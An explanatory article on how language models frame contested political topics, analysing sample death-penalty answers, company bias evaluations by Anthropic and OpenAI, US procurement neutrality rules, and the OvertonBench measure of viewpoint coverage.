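# Framing and One-Sidedness in Language Models' Explanations of Contested Topics

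## What framing is in a model's answer

Framing is selecting and emphasising some aspects of a subject in a way that favours a particular reading of it. Scholars of communication developed the idea mainly for news reports and political speech, but it applies just as well to explanations from language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The difficult cases are contested topics, on which informed people disagree because they weigh values differently, because the facts are unsettled, or both. A model usually answers a question on such a topic with one fluent account, which can favour one side even if every sentence in it is true. In the extreme case, the model gives a single-perspective answer, which explains the topic from one side's viewpoint without showing that others exist or giving them real weight.

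### Selection and salience

The usual starting point is the definition by the communication scholar Robert Entman in *Framing* (1993). To frame is to pick out some aspects of a perceived reality and give them more prominence, or "salience", in a text, so as to promote a particular definition of a problem, account of its causes, moral judgement or remedy. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news. In that frame, a civil war abroad was the problem, communist rebels were its cause, the moral judgement was that they were atheist aggressors, and the remedy was American support for their opponents.

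Salience here means how noticeable, meaningful or memorable a piece of information is to an audience. A writer can raise it by placing the information early, repeating it, or tying it to a familiar symbol. Omissions can matter just as much, because readers who know little about an alternative can't easily weigh it. A writer can do all of this without intending to persuade. Entman wrote that communicators often frame without being aware of it, and that journalists who follow the rules of objective reporting can still produce a story with one dominant frame.

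Researchers distinguish two kinds of framing. Equivalence framing presents the same fact in two logically equivalent wordings. The best-known case is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman recounts. Participants read about a disease expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain; the other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72% of participants. Other participants read about the same programmes described by the number of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain; under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die. In this group, 22% chose the certain option.

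Emphasis framing draws attention to different considerations. In *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, Brugman (2025) gives the example of families losing their homes, which a politician can present as a moral matter (children have a right to safe housing) or an economic one (emergency shelters cost money). Both can be true, but they are different facts and lead a reader to different thoughts. Emphasis and equivalence framing are harder to separate than they seem. Brugman notes that a speaker who chooses "two-thirds support the policy" over "one-third oppose it" hints at their own view, so two logically equivalent sentences may still convey different information.

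A model's answer can contain both equivalence and emphasis framing. "The United States executed 47 people in 2025" and "the United States executed someone about every eight days in 2025" are equivalent frames. But most of what can tilt an explanation of several paragraphs is emphasis, meaning which considerations the model includes and how much weight it gives each.

### Two answers to one question

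Take the question "Should we abolish capital punishment?" and two answers that a model might give. One favours abolition:

> By the end of 2025, 145 countries had abandoned capital punishment in law or in practice. The United States still kills prisoners. It killed 47 that year, the most since 2009. Courts sometimes convict innocent people, and no court can undo an execution. Supporters claim that the death penalty deters murder, but a 2012 National Research Council review found no sound evidence that it does. In November 2026 Gallup put support among US adults at 49%, its first reading below half since 1971.

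The other favours keeping it:

> In a Pew Research Center survey of July 2026, 66% of US adults favoured the death penalty for convicted murderers, six points more than in 2021. Many people think prison is too light a punishment for the most savage killers, and an execution can bring a victim's family some relief. Some statistical studies have concluded that executions save many lives. Critics say that the state might execute an innocent person, but courts overturn a large share of death sentences before execution.

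Both answers would pass a fact-check. The abolition answer's counts of countries and executions match Amnesty International's *Death penalty in 2025* (2026), and the other figures have equally good sources. The slant comes from seven devices.

*Selection* is easiest to see in the polls. The 49% comes from Jones (2026), in Gallup's report *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level*, and the 66% from Oliphant and Cerda (2026), in *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder*. Oliphant and Cerda explain much of the gap. Pew's new figure comes from its online panel, while Gallup's long series comes from telephone interviews. When Pew ran both kinds of poll at nearly the same dates in 2019 and 2020, the online panel showed support 9 to 13 points higher. Each answer also selects its comparison. Gallup called 49% "statistically similar" to the previous year's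 52%, in a passage that Political Wire's *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level* (2026) quotes. Pew's six-point rise since April 2021 shrinks to one point if the baseline is August 2020, when support was 65%.

The two sentences on deterrence show *omission*. Both draw on the National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012), which reviewed more than three decades of research. Some studies concluded that executions save large numbers of lives, some that they increase homicides, and some that they have no effect. The committee judged the research uninformative on all three claims. No study had accounted for the severity of the alternative punishment, such as life without parole, and the studies relied on incomplete or implausible models of how potential murderers perceive the risk of execution. "A lack of evidence is not evidence for or against the hypothesis,"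 the committee wrote. The abolition answer reports that there is no sound evidence that executions deter, but omits that there is also no sound evidence that they don't. The retention answer reports one group of studies and omits the other two groups and the committee's verdict.

In each answer, *order* and *space* favor the same side. The abolition answer opens with 145 countries, and the retention answer opens with a popular majority. In both, the opposing case appears only in the fourth sentence. It takes up 8 of 82 words in the abolition answer and 10 of 78 in the retention answer. Researchers have turned counts like these into formal measures of emphasis.

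*Loaded terms* describe something and judge it at the same time. "Kills prisoners" and "the most savage killers" can both be defended as literally accurate, but few people on the other side of the question would choose them.

*Attribution* is subtler. The abolition answer states the point about irreversible mistakes as fact but presents deterrence as something "supporters claim". The retention answer instead attributes the point about mistakes to "critics". Attribution does not always weaken a point, though. "Many people think" strengthens a moral view by suggesting that it is widely held, whereas "critics say" suggests that it belongs to a faction.

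*Dismissal* goes further, raising an argument only to counter it. In their instructions for labelling models' answers, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, count an argument as dismissed if the text goes on to counter it, but not merely because a phrase such as "some argue" introduces it. Each of the two invented answers above dismisses the only opposing argument it contains. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan also reproduce a real answer, by xAI's model Grok 4, that raises arguments on both sides of a proposed abolition and dismisses those in favour of it.

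This is also why a single opposing sentence is weak evidence of balance. Entman distinguished between including scattered opposing facts and challenging a dominant frame, and argued that reporters who understood the difference could make two interpretations equally accessible to an inattentive reader. Both answers above include an opposing point, but neither point challenges the frame.

### Error, stance, slant and missing viewpoints

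Complaints that an answer is "biased" can refer to at least four real or supposed faults. A factual error is a false statement. A stance is the position an answer takes on the question. A slant is a tendency to favour one political side, whether or not the answer states a position. Missing viewpoints are relevant positions or arguments that the answer leaves out.

The two sample answers are slanted and have large gaps, though they contain no factual error and take no stance, since neither ends in a yes or a no. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan used a professional debater's summaries of the main arguments on each side of 28 topics. The debater listed five arguments for abolishing capital punishment: killing by the state is wrong in principle, and the penalty harms the disenfranchised, is irreversible, wastes resources and fails to deter. The five arguments against abolition are that the penalty helps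 victims' families, is acceptable for severe crimes, is proportional, prevents crime and saves money. The abolition answer asserts at most two of these ten arguments, dismisses one and omits seven. Neither answer mentions cost, unequal treatment of the disenfranchised, or whether the state may kill at all.

Small changes to the example show how the four differ. If a model set out all ten arguments fairly and at equal length but gave the number of US executions in 2025 as 74 instead of 47, its answer would have an error but none of the other faults. An answer that covered only deterrence, but treated the two sides alike and described the research correctly, would be accurate, neutral and unslanted, yet it would lack eight of the ten arguments. An answer that mentioned all ten, but developed five in a paragraph each and listed the other five in a closing sentence, would be complete but slanted.

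Stance and slant are harder to separate. If the fair ten-argument answer ended by recommending abolition, it would have a stance but still have full coverage and no errors. The recommendation would also favour one political side, at least in the United States, where Oliphant and Cerda found that 62% of liberal Democrats opposed the death penalty and 87% of conservative Republicans favoured it. But Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan could not place two of their 28 topics on either a left–right economic scale or a libertarian–authoritarian social one, and a model could take a firm stance on those two without any slant in this sense.

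Answers with the same stance can also differ in framing. In *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 11 openly available models write news headlines on 14 divisive subjects, including the death penalty. They measured stance separately from framing, and split framing into the headlines' content and wording. Models that agreed on a topic still focused on different details, which a test of stance alone would have missed.

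### How a model produces an answer

A language model acquires its abilities in two broad stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text, roughly the next word, across a very large collection of writing, including web pages, books, news, forums and computer code. It learns grammar, facts and the ways people usually talk about a subject. At this point the model can continue any text but is not yet a dependable assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on examples of good answers, on ratings of its own attempts by people or other models, and on written rules. Many developers use the ratings to build a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and then adjust the assistant towards answers with higher scores. Both stages can affect how the model handles a contested topic, and which one contributes more to a lean has to be tested.

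Along with a user's question, a model usually receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company that runs the assistant. These may cover tone, length and the treatment of political subjects. The model also receives the user's earlier messages and sometimes pages from a web search. It uses all this text to calculate how likely each possible next word is. The system then picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Many recent models first write out some private reasoning by the same process. Because the choice of words usually involves some chance, the same question can produce different answers. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan collected five for every combination of model, topic and length.

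<br>

This procedure doesn't require a model to list the viewpoints on a question and give each its share of the answer, though a developer can train it to do that or a user can ask for it. Otherwise, the balance of an answer develops as the model writes, and each sentence has to fit the ones before it. For example, an opening about 145 countries that have abandoned executions leads more naturally to the risk of killing innocent people than to the claims of victims' families.

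The model's answer therefore reads as the work of one author with one view of the subject, even though it draws on writing by people who disagreed. Search engines also select and rank, and each page they list has its own frame, but a page of search results shows the disagreement and the publishers' names, which a reader can use to discount what they wrote. Someone who searched for American opinion on the death penalty in November 2026 could have found Pew's headline that most Americans favour it beside Gallup's that support had dropped below a majority. *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution*, a Newsweek report by Miller (2026), linked the Gallup figure to a recent event in its headline.

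The disagreement appears in a model's answer only if the model includes it. A single answer has an advantage over the three headlines, because a good one can explain that one poll was online and the other by telephone, which none of the headlines does. But it can also give one figure and leave the reader unaware of the other. Links to sources help readers who follow them, though they don't show what the model left out.

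### Four views of a good answer

Views differ on how a model should answer questions about contested topics. One view is that it should be even-handed, answering requests from opposing sides with equal depth, engagement and quality. Another, known as Overton pluralism, is that a single answer should present every reasonable view on the question. A third is that accuracy comes before balance, and that a model should avoid false balance, which means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. A fourth is that no answer can be neutral, because every answer has to select, order and word its material.

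These views differ over values, but they also rest on facts that researchers can investigate. One is whether models' answers lean in practice, and towards which side. If answers that mention both sides still lean in their emphasis, researchers need a way to measure emphasis as well as count viewpoints. Another is whether a lean comes from the training text, from post-training or from the wording of the user's question, since each would call for a different remedy. The urgency of the dispute also depends on whether readers notice a slant and whether it changes what they think.

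## The case for even-handed answers

ChatGPT and Claude answer people of every party, most of whom came for help with something else, whereas readers have usually chosen a newspaper columnist and know the columnist's politics. Supporters of even-handedness conclude that such an assistant should not push users towards a side. By default it should keep its opinions on divisive questions to itself, and it should describe each side in terms that side's members would recognise.

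OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, give different reasons for even-handed answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) opens with "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction" and argues that people can use ChatGPT to learn and explore ideas only if they trust it to be objective. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) emphasizes the user's freedom to decide, and says that models "fail to respect the user's independence" when they argue more persuasively for one side or refuse to engage with the other side's arguments.

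In Claude's constitution, Anthropic also argues that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could have "an outsized effect on society". The constitution is a statement of values and principles that the company released in January 2026 and uses directly in training, as Azar reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). It compares Claude's position with that of "most professionals interacting with the public", who generally don't volunteer their politics. The comparison arguably understates the case for even-handedness, because a doctor who lectures patients about elections reaches a few hundred people and other doctors hold opposing views, while millions of people get their answers from the same few models.

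Describing each side as it would describe itself is harder than staying silent. Anthropic calls this passing the Ideological Turing Test, which means stating an opponent's view so well that the opponent would endorse the statement. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, proposes a similar standard that researchers could measure, "maximum equal approval". As many people as possible on each side should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage should be the same on both sides. An answer on the death penalty that satisfied 80% of supporters and 50% of opponents would fail because the percentages differ. An answer that satisfied 10% of each would meet the equality condition, but its approval would be far too low. Stray does not think accuracy alone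 ensures neutrality, because "there are plenty of ways to be deceptive using only true facts".

Even-handed answers don't have to be vague. Anthropic's constitution condemns "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately noncommittal answers given to avoid controversy, and it calls for several perspectives only where there is no empirical or moral consensus. This condition is meant to prevent false balance, but someone still has to decide when a consensus exists.

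### The companies' rules

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should by default give balanced information on political questions, avoid unsolicited political opinions, make the best case for most viewpoints if asked, and prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. To encourage this, Anthropic uses post-training to reward answers that are closer to a set of written character traits, one of which is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. It also includes instructions on political neutrality in the Claude.ai system prompt.

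These rules apply to the default assistant. Businesses that build products on Claude can change the defaults within limits, and Anthropic says they may configure the model to reflect their own values. A campaign group could therefore run a partisan assistant on the same model if it followed Anthropic's usage policy.

OpenAI publishes its rules for models in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model may adapt its tone or style to hints in the conversation, but only an explicit instruction from a user or developer can override its defaults of objectivity and truthfulness. So a model should not give a more conservative account just because a user's wording sounds conservative, though it may give one if the user asks for it. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as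 ChatGPT. On contested subjects, OpenAI says the goal is to help users "explore multiple perspectives" instead of offering a single answer.

OpenAI presents the Model Spec partly as a target and says its models do not yet fully meet it. Anthropic likewise calls its system prompt an imperfect method. Each company has built a test to measure how far its models follow the rules.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

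Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, compares a model's responses to paired prompts, which address the same topic from opposing political perspectives. One pair, for example, concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The set has 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task. Some prompts ask for a persuasive essay, a story or a joke, while others ask for the research behind a position or the model's own opinion. The model responds once to each prompt.

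An LLM judge, which is a language model that grades other models' answers, then examines the two responses. In the main run the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it scored three things:

- *Even-handedness*: whether both responses are helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- *Opposing perspectives*: whether a response acknowledges the other side through counterarguments, caveats or expressions of uncertainty.
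- *Refusals*: whether the model declines the request.

Six models took the test, with these results for even-handedness:

| Model | Company | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 66% | Yes |

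Anthropic treats the top four models as roughly equal. The last column matters because Anthropic found that system prompts can appreciably change the result, so GPT-5's 89% may not describe ChatGPT as people use it. Refusals were uncommon, at 9% for Llama 4, 5% for Opus 4.1, 3% for Sonnet 4.5 and almost none for Grok 4.

The scores for opposing perspectives were far lower. Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46% of its responses, Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%. A model can therefore score as highly even-handed on this test while most of its answers present only one side. Often that is what the user wanted, as when they ask for a persuasive essay. But it means the main score doesn't show whether any single answer is balanced. The two sample answers on capital punishment above are alike in length, evidence and treatment of the other side, so they would be a well-matched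 pair if one person had asked for the case for abolition and another for the case for retention. Either would still be a poor reply to someone who simply asked whether to abolish the death penalty, because that person would see only one of them.

The set does include analytical and opinion questions, which are closer to ordinary explanation. But they count towards the same average as the essays and jokes, so a high overall score doesn't show how a model explains a topic when the prompt doesn't specify a side.

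Anthropic also checked its judge, Sonnet 4.5, against other models. When GPT-5 graded a sample, it agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, and Opus 4.1 agreed 94% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. If two judges each passed nine pairs in ten, which is about the average in the table, they would agree on 82% of pairs by chance, so 92% agreement is clearly better than chance but less impressive than it first looks.

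Anthropic also compared the overall scores each judge gave the models. For even-handedness, the correlation between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match. Because there were so few models and Llama 4 scored far below the rest, that number depends heavily on whether both judges put it last.

The two judges, Claude and GPT-5, differed most on Llama 4. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, which covers the 250 prompts that GPT-5 graded, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response was pleasant and neutral but never engaged with the request, or in which one side got a noticeably better argument. Claude gave both kinds of pair a failing grade. Claude's stricter standard is more useful for a study of framing, because someone who reads a single answer can't see whether the other side would have gotten a deeper or more persuasive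 one.

Newer Claude models have scored about the same or higher. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives April scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. By October the company was reporting 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) from The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run audit site. The site found no published number of pairs and no named judge for the 99%. It ran 36 pairs of its own, and two judges from outside Anthropic passed Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 34 to 36 of them. That test is too small to confirm or contradict the 99%, since the site's statistical intervals ran from 82% to 100%. With scores at 99%, the original test also has little room left to distinguish good models from better ones.

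### OpenAI's five axes

OpenAI's October 2025 test varies the slant of the question and evaluates each answer separately. It has about 500 prompts, with five questions on each of 100 topics. The five questions are written from charged liberal, neutral liberal, neutral, neutral conservative and charged conservative standpoints. On immigration, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The neutral conservative one asks about the biggest costs of an open border. The charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". The topics come from the main US party platforms and from cultural issues such as gender roles and parenting.

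An LLM judge, GPT-5 thinking, scores each response from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more bias. It looks for five faults, which OpenAI calls axes:

- *User invalidation*: dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms, beyond disagreeing on facts. Putting the user's words in scare quotes is one example.
- *User escalation*: echoing and amplifying the slant of the question.
- *Personal political expression*: presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
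- *Asymmetric coverage*: emphasising one perspective or omitting others where several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for one side.
- *Political refusals*: declining a political question without a valid reason.

A single-perspective answer is close to asymmetric coverage. OpenAI counts one-sided framing and selective evidence as bias even when every fact is correct, so its test covers something that matched requests can miss. Asymmetric coverage was also one of the three faults OpenAI found most often, along with personal opinions and escalation.

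The models showed little or no bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions. Emotionally charged questions produced moderate bias, with liberal ones producing more than conservative ones. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier models, whose worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The 30% figure is hard to interpret because the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. If those answers mark the lowest score a model can realistically reach, avoidable bias fell by more than 30%.

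OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias. That is a share of all responses, including recipes and computer code. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) put politics, public policy and social issues at about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai, based on a week's sample of 250,000. If these subjects were about as common on ChatGPT, one in 10,000 responses overall would equal roughly one in 575 political responses. That rate would still be low, but the estimate depends on the judge detecting subtle slant. OpenAI excluded answers that use web search from the evaluation, and the detailed results are for US English.

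### Neutrality as a condition of sale

Political neutrality is also a condition for selling language models to the US federal government. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It bars agencies from buying systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" (quoted in Fortune, 2025) and describes diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as a threat to reliable AI.

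The order sets two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. This last rule covers only what developers do intentionally, so it barely addresses an unintended lean that a model picks up from its training text.

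Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to apply the order in a memo of 11 December 2025. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), requires every new contract for a language model to include terms on the two principles. Agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report outputs that break the rules. At a minimum, sellers must supply a usage policy, documentation of the model, user guides and a channel for complaints. Agencies can also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests, such as "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics", but the memo does not require models to reach a particular score.

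*In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, stresses that the memo mainly requires disclosure and doesn't prohibit any particular model. An agency can still end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation. National security systems are exempt, although the memo encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. The Department of Energy (2026) was applying the memo to its purchasing by May. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise.

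Critics question both the politics behind even-handedness and its enforcement. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* cites a character trait about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions" as a sign that Anthropic is moving Claude into line with current US political demands. Anthropic did face political pressure. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, had publicly accused the company of pushing liberal ideology. But Anthropic says it has trained models on such traits since early 2024, well before the order. If so, the traits didn't originate with the order, though it may have affected how much the company has worked on them since. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, objects that the memo lets sellers evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to only weak scrutiny.

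### Self-grading and forced choices

Hickok's complaint about sellers also applies to the published tests. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote the definition of bias, the prompts and the grading instructions, and each used its own model as the main judge. They also train their models towards the standards they test. A model's score could rise even if the model improved only on the faults being measured.

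Anthropic has responded by releasing its prompts and grading instructions so that others can rerun or change the test. In April 2026 it also said that three outside organisations were reviewing how its models handle freedom of expression, including political conversations. They are The Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Collective Intelligence Project. The 2025 results are also evidence against crude favouritism, since a Claude judge rated Google's and xAI's models slightly above both Claude models. Anthropic concedes that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias" and that very different measures might give quite different results. Stray's standard would need people from each side to do the judging, and readers may not see the same slant that an LLM judge detects.

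A different kind of test suggests that a model can write equally good speeches for two candidates and still pick the same party's candidate nearly every time it has to choose. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races, with instructions to name one candidate and not to hedge. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Local opinion made only a limited difference. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. An earlier Grok model had scored 96% for even-handedness on Anthropic's test. The two results don't directly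 contradict each other, because the Grok versions differ and the tests measure different things.

OpenAI replied that the study used the developer interface, with a prompt that demanded a recommendation, and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The consumer apps had declined to choose. This is a fair objection to treating the 97% as a description of ordinary answers, and the apps' refusals fit the rule that a model should keep its opinions to itself by default. Parikh gave two answers, reported in a Ukrainian account of the study, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026). First, simple prompts got the consumer apps to recommend candidates, and their choices largely matched the earlier ones. Second, he argued that the same leanings could show up in answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election.

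How often people ask for a choice affects how much this matters. In Anthropic's October sample, only about 0.01% of US conversations included requests about whom or what to vote for. But Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that people were much more likely to want help weighing their options or deciding in judicial races, ballot measures and other lower-profile contests. Voters in those contests tend to have fewer other sources to check the model's answer against.

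A study of ordinary ChatGPT accounts gives some support to Parikh's point about indirect questions. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), Princeton researchers had 160 users in five states put election questions to their own accounts in the last days before the midterms, with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and off. ChatGPT recommended a vote in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. With memory on, however, its answers moved slightly towards the user's own party, by about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, and the difference seemed to come from what they emphasised. The analysis is preliminary. A rule against volunteering opinions can't prevent this kind of slant, because the answers stated no opinion.

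## The case for covering every reasonable view

An answer can state no opinion, treat Democrats and Republicans alike and still leave out most of what people think. Supporters of Overton pluralism, who want a single answer to present every reasonable view, see this as the main weakness of even-handedness. Contested topics often have more than two sides, so comparing how a model treats two of them can miss the others.

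In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Americans whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. The question offers two options, but the participants fell into six groups. The largest, about 61%, wanted stricter laws to reduce violence. About 5% accepted the need for regulation but also affirmed Second Amendment rights, a position that a two-sided answer could easily leave out.

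Poole-Dayan and colleagues argue that a single centrist or generic answer can look neutral while omitting minority views. On free speech, for instance, a model might treat American law as the standard and neglect other democratic traditions. That omission favours neither US party, so a test that pairs liberal and conservative prompts would probably not detect it.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, trace part of the problem to post-training. When developers train a model on many people's ratings, they usually fit it to an average preference and treat disagreement as noise. Sorensen and colleagues also argue that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation, and that many societies value accepting competing views for its own sake.

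### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with it. A reasonable answer needs only "suggestive, but inconclusive, evidence" or the agreement of "significant swaths of the population". Developers may add their own restrictions, such as safety rules. All the reasonable answers to a question make up its Overton window, a term from political science for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time.

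The roadmap then defines three things that "pluralism" could mean for a model:

- *Overton pluralism*: the model presents everything in the window and nothing outside it.
- *Steerable pluralism*: the model faithfully reflects a particular perspective when someone specifies one.
- *Distributional pluralism*: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the difference with an invented question about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic answer would cover three positions: expand them broadly, expand them with exemptions, or keep current access. A steerable model told to prioritise people with limited mobility would reason coherently from that priority. If residents split 50%, 30% and 20% across the three positions, a distributional model would give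 the three answers in those proportions.

Of the three kinds of pluralism, only Overton pluralism requires a single answer to show the disagreement. Distributional pluralism suits researchers who want to simulate a survey, but it does little for someone who asks once. Half of the people who asked about car-free streets would get only the case for broad expansion. Steerable pluralism helps only users who already know which perspective to ask for.

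### How OvertonBench counts viewpoints

Poole-Dayan and colleagues turned the definition into a test, OvertonBench. If *W(x)* is the set of reasonable viewpoints on a question *x*, and *M(x)* is the model's answer, then

$$\text{Coverage}(M,x)=\frac{1}{|W(x)|}\sum_{y\in W(x)}\mathbf{1}\{y\in M(x)\}$$

The term inside the sum equals 1 if the answer covers viewpoint *y* and 0 if it doesn't, so coverage is the fraction of existing viewpoints that the answer covers. A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions, with a maximum of 1.

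Finding the viewpoints is the difficult part. The researchers recruited 1,208 English-speaking participants in the United States, sampled to represent the country by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant received three of 60 questions, 15 of them political and the rest on subjects such as religion, family and work. For each question, participants wrote a short statement of their own view and voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other people. They also read answers from eight models and rated how well each represented their perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully").

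A clustering algorithm, adapted from the Polis system for mapping opinion in large groups, identified the viewpoints from the votes by grouping people who tended to agree and disagree with the same statements. For each question, it chose the number of groups that separated people most cleanly. On average, people approved of 85% of the statements by other members of their group and 49% of those by outsiders. Some of that gap is built in, because the same votes formed the groups, but it does suggest that people in the same group hold similar views.

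An answer covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it give the answer an average rating of at least 4. They decide whether the model has represented their view, whereas other tests rely on a researcher's checklist.

The basic score counts every viewpoint equally, while a weighted version counts each one by the share of participants who hold it. Suppose an answer on gun control represents only the views of the 61% who want stricter laws and the 5% with the mixed position. It covers two of six viewpoints, so its basic score is 0.33. Its weighted score is about 0.66, because the two groups make up about two-thirds of the participants.

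Poole-Dayan and colleagues present this as a hypothetical case, but the figures match the result for OpenAI's o4-mini. The other seven models scored zero on gun control, so none of the six groups felt mostly represented by any of their answers. But a zero doesn't show whether the answers left a view out or mentioned it too briefly to satisfy its supporters. An answer that gave each group one sentence, for example, might have earned a 3 from everyone.

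### What the test found

The eight models, all released by mid-2025, had a mean score of 0.39 after an adjustment for the difficulty of the questions. They did worse on politics:

| Model | All 60 questions | 15 political questions | 45 other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
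| o4-mini | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The ranking of the models means little, because only Gemma differed from the average over all 60 questions by more than chance would explain, and DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the others. The overall scores are more informative. An answer that satisfied exactly one group on every question would score 0.169, so the models did more than give one side's view. But even when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight answers covered it, the score reached only 0.687, which means someone who read all eight would still miss almost a third of the viewpoints.

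The models left out some people in the largest groups as well as minorities. A model that satisfied only the largest group on each question would get a weighted score of 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 beat that, at 0.530. The researchers suggest that people in large groups may rate the same answer less consistently, which would make an average of 4 harder to reach.

They later tested three newer models on the political questions, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict the ratings participants would have given. The newer models were not reliably more pluralistic. Grok 4 (0.35) and GPT-5.1 (0.33) scored near the top of the range, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, lower than any of the original eight.

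### Coverage and neutrality

If a bland answer looks neutral because it omits minority views, the models that seem most neutral should tend to cover less. Poole-Dayan and colleagues checked this against ratings of political slant that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had collected from readers in 2025. The correlation between coverage and neutrality was −0.41, so models that covered more viewpoints tended to look more slanted. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest coverage on the political questions and ranked second most slanted in the readers' ratings.

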